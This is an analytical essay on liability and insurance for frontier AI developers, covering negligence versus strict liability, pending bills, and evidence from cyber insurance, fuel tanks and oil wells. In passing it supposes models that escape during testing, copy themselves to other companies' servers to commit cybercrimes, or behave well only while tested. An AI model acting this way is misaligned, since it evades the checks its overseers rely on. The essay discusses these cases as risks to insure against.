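The bill does not require insurance or charge developers for near misses. It would make a developer worth $100 billion pay for a $10 billion accident, but it would do little about a $5 trillion one. Weil proposes compulsory insurance and punitive damages to address accidents of that size.

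### Benefits that developers do not collect

Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence should remain the main basis for suing AI developers. He objects to strict liability mainly because a developer would pay for all the harm its models do while collecting only part of the benefit.

Suppose a model answers medical questions for 100 million people. In one year its advice saves 1,000 lives, but 100 people die after it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. The developer makes a profit of $300 million. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the 100 separate deaths would together count as a catastrophe, and the developer would owe about $1 billion. It would have owed nothing if 99 people had died. The developer would be better off financially if it closed the service, but that would lead to a net increase of 900 deaths a year.

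Weil responds that governments should reward useful AI directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make developers pay for harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a model responds to a particular question. If a wrong answer could cost the developer $10 million and a right one earns it a few cents, the developer will train the model to refuse. To change that, a subsidy would have to reward each helpful answer, and no government could run such a scheme.

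Ramakrishnan's argument is the more convincing one for everyday products. It is much weaker for a single accident that kills 1,000 people, because few useful services need to pose such a risk. A legislature could avoid most of the problem by counting only deaths from a single event.

Misuse raises the same difficulty. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a digital wallet and steal the money. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay simply because its model taught the thief to program. In another example, a university carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases. He would hold the university liable, but not the original developer unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. The Future of Life Institute's bill would do nearly the opposite once the harm was large enough.

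One could limit strict liability to dangerous abilities, such as designing a new virus. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be hard to decide which abilities count. A model that can find flaws in complicated software could help attackers, but also the people who fix those flaws. Deciding whether releasing the model is justified means weighing risks against benefits, which courts already do in negligence cases.

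### Changing negligence instead of replacing it

Negligence law rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a careless developer's AI sales agent may have no claim. Ramakrishnan would fill this gap by letting people sue when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it.

He would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model encourages a user to commit suicide, for example, a jury could infer negligence from that behaviour alone, without expert evidence. This would help victims who cannot find an independent expert, since many people who understand these systems have worked for the companies that build them. The developer could still win by showing it had taken reasonable care.

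Treating AI models as products would help some victims too. Product liability law combines strict liability rules with rules closer to negligence, and a federal court in Florida has already allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to proceed. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a second model bill, which would classify frontier AI models as products under state law. But product liability covers things a company sells or distributes, so it would probably not cover a model that escaped during testing or was stolen, while negligence covers both.

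Ramakrishnan also disputes the claim that negligence law ignores whether a company should have built the system at all. Pennsylvania's highest court accepted in 2014 that a company can be negligent simply for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. A court could likewise find that releasing a dangerous model was careless, however well the developer had tested it. This would deter the worst releases, but a developer whose release carried a 1% chance of causing 1,000 deaths might still pay nothing if a court found the release reasonable.

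### Developers that could go bankrupt

Ramakrishnan gives an example of the advantage that negligence has when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. A developer worth $5 billion has a model that might do $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three sets of precautions. His figures imply the following costs under strict liability:

| Precautions | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to developer | Expected cost to society |
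|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive precautions, but the developer chooses the basic ones. A negligence rule does not necessarily change this. If the court demands the comprehensive precautions, the developer still chooses the basic ones, because escaping liability would cost $200 million and the basic ones have an expected cost of $60 million. But if the court would accept the advanced precautions, the developer buys them, because they cost only $50 million.

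A richer developer takes more care under either rule. It buys the comprehensive precautions once it is worth more than $30 billion under negligence, or $37.5 billion under strict liability. Negligence therefore has a small advantage in this example, and none for a developer worth $100 billion.

Either rule can also discourage a company from investigating its own products. A record of a danger helps people who sue the company, and proof that the company knew about it can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan worries about this more for AI than for other products, because the public depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. He suggests higher damages for developers that fail to look for harm or report it. Directors who had not hired independent investigators before a catastrophe might have to pay personally.

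He thinks strict liability would give developers more reason to make harm hard to trace to their models. Victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to show which model was used if the attacker downloaded it than if the attacker used the developer's own service, which keeps records. A strictly liable developer might therefore prefer to release the weights, even though that is riskier. Under negligence, a jury could hold that riskier choice against the developer. The Future of Life Institute's five-year rule would not remove this incentive, because victims would still have to identify the model.

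### Paying twice for insurance

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, makes a different objection. A strictly liable company adds the cost of accidents to its prices, so its customers are in effect buying insurance along with the product. Many already have health and disability insurance that covers some of the same losses, so they pay for that coverage twice.

Compensating victims through the courts is also expensive. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) reports that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, and the rest goes to lawyers and other costs. He puts the victims' share at 85% in the federal programme that compensates people for vaccine injuries. To give a victim $100,000, a company would therefore pay about $200,000 through the courts, but about $118,000 through a programme like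 the vaccine one.

Geistfeld's point is a good reason not to use strict liability for every small injury to a customer, but it is much weaker when an AI system kills 1,000 bystanders. They never bought the product, and health insurance would not support their families. The threat of a $10 billion bill may also lead the developer to prevent the accident, which the victims' own insurance cannot do.

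### Whether lawsuits or regulators should come first

Under any liability rule, a court acts only after somebody has been hurt. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued that tort law should fill the gap until governments regulate AI, and then play a supporting role. If they had to choose only one, they would probably choose regulation.

They point out that a woman whose bank details are stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Lawsuits can take years, and most settle without producing a ruling that other companies could follow. Like Trout, they worry that the threat of damages will not deter developers that underestimate the danger.

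Weil wrote his article in reply and calls tort law the centrepiece of AI policy. He argues that regulators, like juries, must estimate the risk, but have to do so before anyone has seen how a system fails. He expects some of their rules to be too strict and others too lax, and thinks a company that complies has little reason to look for better precautions. He relies on compulsory insurance to deal with overconfident developers, but the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could do this well.

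The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both would use lawsuits and regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep lawsuits even under strong regulation, partly because companies find it harder to influence fifty states' courts than one agency. Weil would use regulation where no lawsuit could succeed. For example, nobody could successfully sue Meta if it released a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then hurried in response and caused an accident.

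They disagree about whether anyone can write useful safety rules in advance. Weil says that no set of rules, short of a worldwide ban above some level of capability, would guarantee that AI systems are safe. But lawsuits have this problem too. If a developer doesn't know how to make a system safe, the threat of damages can only persuade it to do more research or wait. A regulator can order a developer to wait even if the developer doesn't believe in the danger.

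Ramakrishnan has since moved further towards regulation. In September 2024, he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to govern AI, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In his 2026 article, he says that they are now emerging, and calls for laws that make developers investigate and reduce their risks and give independent bodies the power to check that they do. He also warns that a lawsuit can make a developer more dangerous, because a company that expects to lose everything in court might race to build a more powerful system in the hope of earning enough to survive.

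### Protection for certified developers

Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they accept oversight. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose to be certified by one of these bodies, which would audit it every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

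A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body was too lenient, the commission could take away its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection at once. This should discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body. The scheme would not protect a developer whose model escaped during a test and began defrauding people.

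Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Someone who loses money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, because people use telephones for almost everything and the company could not pay for all the harm people do with them. He also imagines a world where people have the minds of apes until one of them finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. If the spring's owner had to pay for all the harm his customers later did with their intelligence, he would soon stop selling the water.

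The comparison is weaker where developers can control what their products do. A phone company cannot stop fraud without listening to everyone's calls, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to design a virus. Ball includes monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards a frontier developer should provide. He also accepts that many industries with this kind of protection from liability are heavily regulated.

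The protection would also leave some victims with almost nothing. If a terrorist with $30,000 used a certified model to kill 1,000 people, the victims' families could recover $30 for each death. Ball proposed in Hyperdimensional that AI companies and their customers should settle liability by contract, but a reader objected that injured strangers have no contract with the developer. A compensation fund that certified developers paid into would partly meet this objection.

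Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that such protection would stop safety practices from improving, because a developer that had met the standard would gain little by doing more. Ball hopes that competing private bodies would keep finding better methods. But these bodies would be competing for developers' business, which would also give them a reason to make their methods cheap.

### Whether heavy liability would amount to a ban

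Ball fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back months while China catches up. He points to the 1980s, when uncertainty about lawsuits left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care centres struggling to find affordable insurance. Ramakrishnan also thinks liability has probably driven some valuable vaccines off the market.

Liability alone would not ban the most dangerous AI systems, because a company can lose only what it owns. Weil's compulsory insurance could ban them, because a developer could not release a system whose risks it could neither insure nor cover with its own money. Weil accepts this, and argues that strict liability discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. That is true only if the developer collects most of the benefits, and the developer of the medical service above did not.

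Liability might hurt small companies more than large ones. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow, wanted Congress to block state AI laws because a patchwork of liability rules would hurt small developers. Weil (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Liability* that blocking those laws would leave nothing in their place. The Future of Life Institute's bill would not apply directly to most small companies, because few can afford the large training runs it covers. But many start-ups build on free downloadable models, and five years of strict liability might persuade large developers to stop releasing them.

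A developer could also move abroad. Under the model bill, it would still be liable if it harmed a resident of the state or offered its model there, but collecting damages would be harder. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce one another's tort judgments, but he concedes that it may not be feasible.

### One accident under each law

Suppose an AI system kills 1,000 people. Its developer had published all the safety reports that the law required and had not been reckless. What it owed would vary enormously:

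| Law or proposal | Status | What the developer would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Proposed to states in July 2026 | Full damages |
| Ball's certification scheme | Proposed in 2025 | Nothing if it was certified and a customer misused the system; otherwise, whatever ordinary tort law requires |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Damages and a penalty if it had failed to take reasonable care |
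| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nothing beyond ordinary tort law |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Returned to committee in May 2026 | Nothing |
| US AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025 | Damages if the system was defective or lacked proper warnings |
| US SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in late 2026 | Damages if the system did something unintended |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Damages if it was at fault, with easier proof for victims |
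| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Damages if the system was defective, even without fault |

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophes. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan, but a good plan would not have been decisive. The governor vetoed the bill and a year later signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine would be 0.01% of the $10 billion loss, and a developer that had filed its reports would not owe it. The victims would still have to prove negligence in the usual way.

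Illinois SB 3444 would protect developers most. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A merely careless developer would therefore owe nothing. The developer at the start of this section would not reduce its liability by spending $20 million to halve its 1% risk, unless a court would consider it reckless not to. Ball's scheme protects developers less, since it covers only misuse by other people, and its conditions are much stricter, since they include outside audits.

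OpenAI supported the bill (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, April 2026). PPC Land (2026) describes this as a shift for the company, which had mostly opposed restrictive bills. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass, and on 22 May the state senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly). Illinois legislators did pass a separate bill that requires safety reports and yearly outside audits but gives victims no new right to sue (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). In June, that bill was awaiting the governor's signature.

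Members of Congress have proposed both more liability and less. The AI LEAD Act would let victims and state and federal attorneys general sue developers under product liability law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. The RISE Act would instead protect developers that disclosed how they trained their models (VentureBeat, 2025). A Senate draft from March 2026 would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

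The SAFE AI Act would combine liability with regulation. The news site Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Developers would probably be liable if a model killed 1,000 people without being told to, but perhaps not if it did exactly what a terrorist asked. The bill had one Republican backer in early December, and Congress had not passed it or either of the two main competing bills.

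The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would still have required proof of fault, but courts could have ordered developers to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects without proof of fault. Published safety reports would not excuse a defective system. But a developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. Where the defence applies, developers again have little financial reason to pay for research into dangers that nobody yet knows how to detect.

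## Whether insurers would make AI developers safer

Insurers will probably pay much of the compensation under whichever liability rule a legislature chooses. Trout cites estimates that liability insurers pay about 90% of the money tort victims receive. He and Weil would both require developers to buy insurance, and they expect insurers to act partly as regulators by charging risky developers more or refusing to cover them. This works only if insurers can tell which developers are riskier.

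### What cyber insurers did not do

Officials once had the same hopes for insurance against computer crime. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, describe how those hopes failed. In 2002, California passed the first US law that made companies report thefts of personal information. Customers who learned of thefts began to sue, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand this market. It expected insurers to learn from claims which defences worked, offer discounts to companies that used them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than an agency could write rules.

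The cyber insurance market did grow, but in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) say they think it has done little for security. Insurers lacked data, because the law did not make companies report most kinds of attack and few companies volunteered the information. Attackers also kept changing their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. In 2019 and 2020, insurers received far more claims than they expected for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

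Insurers also had trouble judging how secure a customer was. Most relied on long questionnaires, which asked, for example, whether the company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). A company could truthfully answer yes even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. An inspection would have found the gap, but brokers and customers disliked intrusive ones, and an insurer that insisted on one could lose the customer to a competitor. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security usually paid the same as before.

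Even insurers' claims records did not always show which defences had failed. After a cyberattack, the insurer often supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation, and Schwarcz and Wolff say these lawyers sometimes kept this information out of the records in case of a lawsuit. This could reduce the customer's liability but make the next attack harder to prevent.

Cyber insurers also faced the risk of very large losses, because thousands of companies use the same operating systems and cloud providers, and one flaw could produce claims from many customers at once. Many insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold and excluding attacks by foreign states or on critical infrastructure, which meant they would save no money by preventing the excluded losses.

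Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of this to happen again with AI, except for accidents such as self-driving car crashes, which are hard to hide and common enough for insurers to build reliable models. But nobody may ever find out that an attacker used AI to write malicious software, and experts do not agree on how to make a general-purpose model safe. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government require companies to report accidents, test their systems and submit to audits.

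They admit that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers, and an agency has no obvious advantage over an insurer if neither knows which safeguards work. But companies can't avoid an agency's questions by choosing a different agency, and the agency can collect reports from every company. In cybersecurity, though, Congress did not pass a broad reporting law until 2022, two decades after California did.

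The record of cyber insurance is limited as evidence because nobody knows how secure companies would have been without insurance. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives nervous insurers some credit for making multi-factor authentication standard. That is plausible, but companies also had other reasons to adopt it.

### Trout's reply

Trout answered Schwarcz and Wolff in January 2026. He has a stake in the dispute because his employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is one of several start-ups that help insurers price AI risk and offer cover for it. He says he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not pay for it.

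Trout accepts that moral hazard is real, but argues that insurance can still reduce harm where companies' incentives to take care were already weak. If a company was already paying the full cost of its accidents and judging their risk correctly, insurance could only weaken its incentives. But AI developers are racing one another and can't pay for a catastrophe, and Trout adds that young companies tend to neglect unlikely disasters. Insurers aren't in that race, and the law requires them to hold reserves for rare losses.

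Trout expects insurers to do the most good with large accidents that harm outsiders. When a power tool injures the people who buy it, the maker loses customers, so it has a reason to improve the tool even without insurance. A bystander hurt by an AI system that escaped during testing was not a customer, so the developer lacks that reason to prevent the harm. Trout does not expect insurers to prevent deliberate attacks, because people can't insure themselves against the consequences of their own crimes.

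Trout argues that cyber insurers have started to price risk better. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, partly with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They have also agreed on a few defences that customers must have, including multi-factor authentication. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper way to verify what customers told it. Insurers of AI have a similar problem, since they often can't see which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist.

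Scanning partly answers the complaint about questionnaires, because a scan can find the old account that somebody forgot to protect. It is less clear what an insurer would scan for at an AI developer. Trout suggests red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and notes that this is far cheaper with a model than with a nuclear plant. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failure, the tester can be about 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 such trials. But the trials provide little evidence about situations the testers didn't think of, or about a system that behaves well only because it is being tested. Trout makes an exception for AI systems that scheme against their creators.

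He also argues that premiums can help even if they ignore how careful a company is. A premium based on size and use rises as the company does more, so the company pays something for the extra risk. Cyber insurers use measures like these and make a profit, which suggests the measures track total losses reasonably well. Their profit doesn't show that they prevented any losses, since an insurer can profit from a dangerous industry by charging enough.

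### How much a premium could add

Without insurance, the developer worth $100 billion won't spend $1 billion to halve a 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster, because doing so reduces its own expected loss by only $500 million. If the law required it to carry Trout's $2 billion of cover at an 8% premium, it would pay $160 million a year. If the insurer could verify the precaution and halved the premium, the developer would save another $80 million in a year. Its total saving would then be $580 million, still less than the $1 billion the precaution costs.

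The premium matters more to a developer that underestimates the danger. If it thinks the chance of disaster is only 0.1%, it values the precaution at $50 million without insurance and $130 million with it. With insurance, it would pay $80 million for a precaution that it would otherwise refuse. This supports Trout's claim that insurance helps most where judgement is poor, but only if the insurer can see the precaution. If the premium depends on revenue instead, the developer still values the precaution at only $50 million.

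An insurer could also demand the safeguard as a condition of cover. If the developer must have insurance and can't get it elsewhere, this could have a much larger effect than a discount. But the insurer has only $2 billion at stake. Halving a 1% risk saves it an expected $10 million, so it has little financial reason to demand a $1 billion precaution, or to spend more than a few million dollars finding out whether the developer needs one.

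A premium based on size would restrain activity only slightly, because $160 million is 0.16% of the developer's value. Revenue would be a particularly bad measure of activity. One of Trout's examples of a catastrophe is a model that copies itself to other companies' servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. A model still in testing has earned no revenue, so building it would not have raised a premium based on revenue.

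### How well insurers priced a nuclear accident

Insurers can inspect a developer for catastrophic risks only if they have some idea what to look for and how much it matters. Trout thinks they can work this out even with very little data, and his main example is nuclear power. In the 1970s, he reports, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The estimate in the latest government report at the time was once every 20,000. With 95 reactors, that would mean an incident about every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 210 years by the government's. Trout says only the insurers' estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude.

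That is impressive if both estimates were for the same kind of accident. Faults that operators bring under control are much more common than meltdowns, so an estimate that included such faults would be higher. A handful of accidents is also limited evidence for which estimate is right. The chance of exactly one serious accident in 1,000 reactor-years is about 21% at the insurers' rate and 5% at the government's, so that outcome would favour the insurers' estimate by only about four to one.

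Insurers also have a good reason to overestimate risk, because they lose money if they charge too little. Their estimate may have been better because of this caution rather than a better understanding of reactors. This may not matter much for deterrence, since a cautious insurer would be a useful check on an overconfident AI developer, and might be more useful than an expert with nothing to lose.

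Trout partly credits the insurers for the more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American plants that followed. But the regulator and the industry's own inspectors were also working on those plants, and there was no similar group of uninsured plants to compare them with.

Insurers have also been badly wrong about rare losses. They paid $32.5 billion after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then quickly limited their cover for terrorism or stopped selling it. Trout argues that they had been covering terrorism without thinking about it, and that they price catastrophes well when they cover them knowingly. He therefore proposes that insurers work through imagined AI disasters before they sell policies. But insurers knowingly covered ransomware and still failed to predict how many claims would arrive, which does not fit his explanation well.

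Insurers would have to price an AI catastrophe before seeing one, as in the nuclear case. Nuclear insurers at least knew what a reactor was supposed to do and how its parts could fail. If AI developers can't say why a model behaves as it does, an insurer may have to guess, and could be wrong by a factor of 50 as easily as the government was.

### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that insurers can prevent accidents comes from petrol stations. Steel fuel tanks rust underground and leak into drinking water, and cleaning up a bad leak can cost more than a small station is worth. In the late 1980s, new federal rules made owners prove they could pay, by buying at least $1 million of insurance or by joining a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds, which typically charged about $100 a tank each year and got most of their money from a tax on fuel. An owner with a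 rusting 30-year-old tank paid the same as an owner with a new one.

By the mid-1990s, claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so tank owners there needed private insurance from July 1995. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used this difference to test whether private insurers made owners more careful. Their data covered about 236,000 tanks over 14 years.

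Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One large insurer's yearly price ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. For a station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks, replacing them a year early saved about $3,300 in premiums and added an estimated $2,700 to the cost of replacement. Of three insurers asked to quote for a system dating from 1975, one refused to cover it.

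| State | Insurance after mid-1995 | Leaks a year per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Leaks a year per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, because federal rules were also forcing owners to replace or upgrade old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues calculate that this difference amounted to more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. About half of the difference came from stations that stayed open but got rid of more of their old tanks. The other half came from the closure of sites that were especially likely to leak.

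Michigan started with more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have been about 3.5 per 100 sites instead of 2.56. On that comparison, private insurance prevented nearly 2,000 leaks, still a large effect. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden more leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because hiding a leak could cost $11,000 a day in penalties and inspectors tested the site whenever an owner removed a tank. They still wanted other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

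Michigan's Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board, however, concluded in *The Report* (2013) that private insurance was "not the best method" of protecting the public predictably and reliably from leaks, and recommended a new state programme. Six of the board's nine members came from oil companies or trade groups for fuel sellers, which had an interest in cheaper cover. But the board and the economists may both be right, because private insurance could be good at preventing leaks without reliably paying for those that occur.

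This is strong evidence against Schwarcz and Wolff's most general worry, since insurers priced by risk and owners responded. It also supports Trout's objection to national funds that charge careful and careless companies the same rate. It doesn't show that insurance is better than no insurance, because the stations in Illinois and Indiana had cover too.

The tank insurers also had an easier job than AI insurers would. They could learn a tank's age and material from a form, and they knew from thousands of leaks that both mattered. An AI developer can list its safety tests, but insurers have no record of past catastrophes to show which tests deserve a discount.

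*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that insurance reduced toxic releases from gas stations' fuel tanks. It offers another reason to use insurers. A regulator has too few staff to check how every station maintains its tanks, but it can easily check whether each station is insured. That reason is much weaker for AI, because a government that needed to watch only five developers could afford to inspect them all itself.

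### Oil drillers in Texas

We can learn little from fuel tanks about companies that had been free to run up debts they couldn't pay, because the state funds had already taken over most of the cost. Texas provides a more direct test. A driller is supposed to plug a well when it stops producing, but a small company could go bankrupt and leave the well to the state. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring drillers to buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based the price partly on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied the law's effects.

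The rule took effect for each driller when it renewed its yearly licence, starting in March 2002. The state chose the renewal months, so drillers could not delay the rule by picking a later date. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that 28.3% of the smallest fifth of firms left the industry that year, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share went from 7.0% to 7.1%. Production by the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5% when the rule took effect for them, with no measurable fall around renewals in other years.

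The environment benefited too. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by firms leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about three, and the average rate of rule violations fell by about 23%. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers broke noticeably fewer water-protection rules afterwards, while large drillers' compliance did not change meaningfully. The improvement came partly from better practices and partly from the worst firms leaving and larger firms with better records taking over their production.

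Boomhower's results fit Shavell's model very well, because the rule changed the behaviour of firms that could not have paid for their damage and did little to change firms that could. But the results are not very encouraging for Trout's $2 billion mandate. Four-fifths of the Texas firms had revenue of less than about $1.05 million a year, and plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, so the cover could be large compared with what a small driller owned. A developer worth $100 billion could already pay a $2 billion claim itself, so for losses of that size it resembles the large drillers, whose behaviour hardly changed.

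For a $5 trillion loss, the same developer is in the position of the smallest driller. The evidence from Texas suggests that enough cover would make it behave differently or leave the industry, but nobody will sell it that much. A start-up worth $1 billion is the closest match to the firms that Boomhower studied, and a $2 billion requirement might well force it out of the industry. The remaining developers would be larger and better able to pay, but not necessarily safer. The large Texas drillers already had better records than the small ones, whereas the largest AI developers may be building the most dangerous systems.

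### Passing the danger to someone who can't pay

An insurance rule also has to stop companies from moving dangerous activities to a firm with few assets to lose. Trout cites Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins's 1990 study of large, long-term hazards as evidence that limited assets affect how firms behave. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises work on the problem in oil and gas by Sarah Armitage, Boomhower and Catherine Hausman, who examined hundreds of thousands of wells in four states between 1992 and 2023.

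About 8% of wells were sold in a typical year, and the least valuable ones tended to go to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, wells that no longer produced were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than similar unsold wells. The gap was about 9 points when a large company had sold the well to a small one. Some of these sales were probably harmless, because a small company with low costs can keep a poor well running for longer, but that can't easily explain why owners left wells unplugged after they stopped producing.

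AI developers would find it harder to transfer training to a small company, which can buy an old well but usually can't afford the computers needed to train one of the most advanced models. Once a model is trained, though, the developer can copy it to a small company at almost no cost. An insurance rule that applied only to whoever was running the model would encourage such transfers. Trout's rule is much harder to escape because the original developer stays liable.

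### What would settle the dispute

Premiums are the easiest evidence to check. Schwarcz and Wolff predict that premiums will depend on a company's size and industry, but most of the benefits Trout hopes for require them to depend on its safety practices as well. If a developer that passed an independent audit paid half as much as a similar one that failed, Schwarcz and Wolff would be wrong about an important part of the AI market. If audit results didn't affect premiums, Trout could still argue that premiums restrained activity, but he would have little reason to expect them to make developers more careful.

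There are so few AI developers that two similar ones would be hard to find. A researcher could instead send insurers descriptions of invented developers that differed only in their audit results, and ask for quotes. Recording what insurers refused to cover would also be useful, because an insurer that turned down a profitable customer until the customer fixed a dangerous model would be acting much more like a regulator than one that offered a 5% discount for fixing it.

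Even a large discount would not prove developers had become safer, since they might learn to pass the audit without changing much else. Researchers would need to count accidents, which could take a while with only a few developers. Suppose five developers have a total of 100 reportable accidents in the year before an insurance rule and 77 in the year after, the same 23% improvement as in Texas. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve. If accidents instead fell from 200 in the two years before the rule to 154 in the two years after, the gap would be much less likely to be due to chance.

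Those counts would be useless if developers hid accidents to keep their premiums low. Tank owners had trouble hiding leaks because an inspector would eventually test the soil, but a failed AI experiment may leave no trace outside the company. As a remedy, both Trout and his critics want laws that force companies to disclose more.

Insurers could also write down how often they expect certain smaller accidents, such as a model escaping from a test environment, and compare these forecasts with what actually happens. A government agency and a panel of outside experts could make their own forecasts at the same time. An insurer that predicted these accidents well might still be wrong about a catastrophe, because the causes could be different. But if an insurer's forecasts were no better than guesses based on the developer's revenue, there would be little reason to trust its price for covering an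 unprecedented disaster.

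## How much of an AI disaster could be paid for

However well an insurer prices AI risk, it pays a claim only up to the policy's limit, and in late 2026 those limits are low. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, sells cover against errors by AI models with a limit of $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Armilla, a start-up, sells up to $25 million of cover. CSIS cites a 2025 press report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.006% of a $5 trillion disaster.

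### What insurers will sell

George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told The Wall Street Journal (republished by Hindustan Times) that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). When Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

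In AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. They worry more about a fault in a popular model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Ten thousand businesses with $1 million of cover each could together claim $10 billion.

Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers already carry is in policies that neither grant nor exclude cover for it. A business with this "silent" cover may not learn whether it is insured until a court decides. CSIS gives the example of Meta, which faced thousands of claims over social media addiction. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it.

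Insurers are now preparing to exclude AI openly. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains what each one removes from a company's general liability policy:

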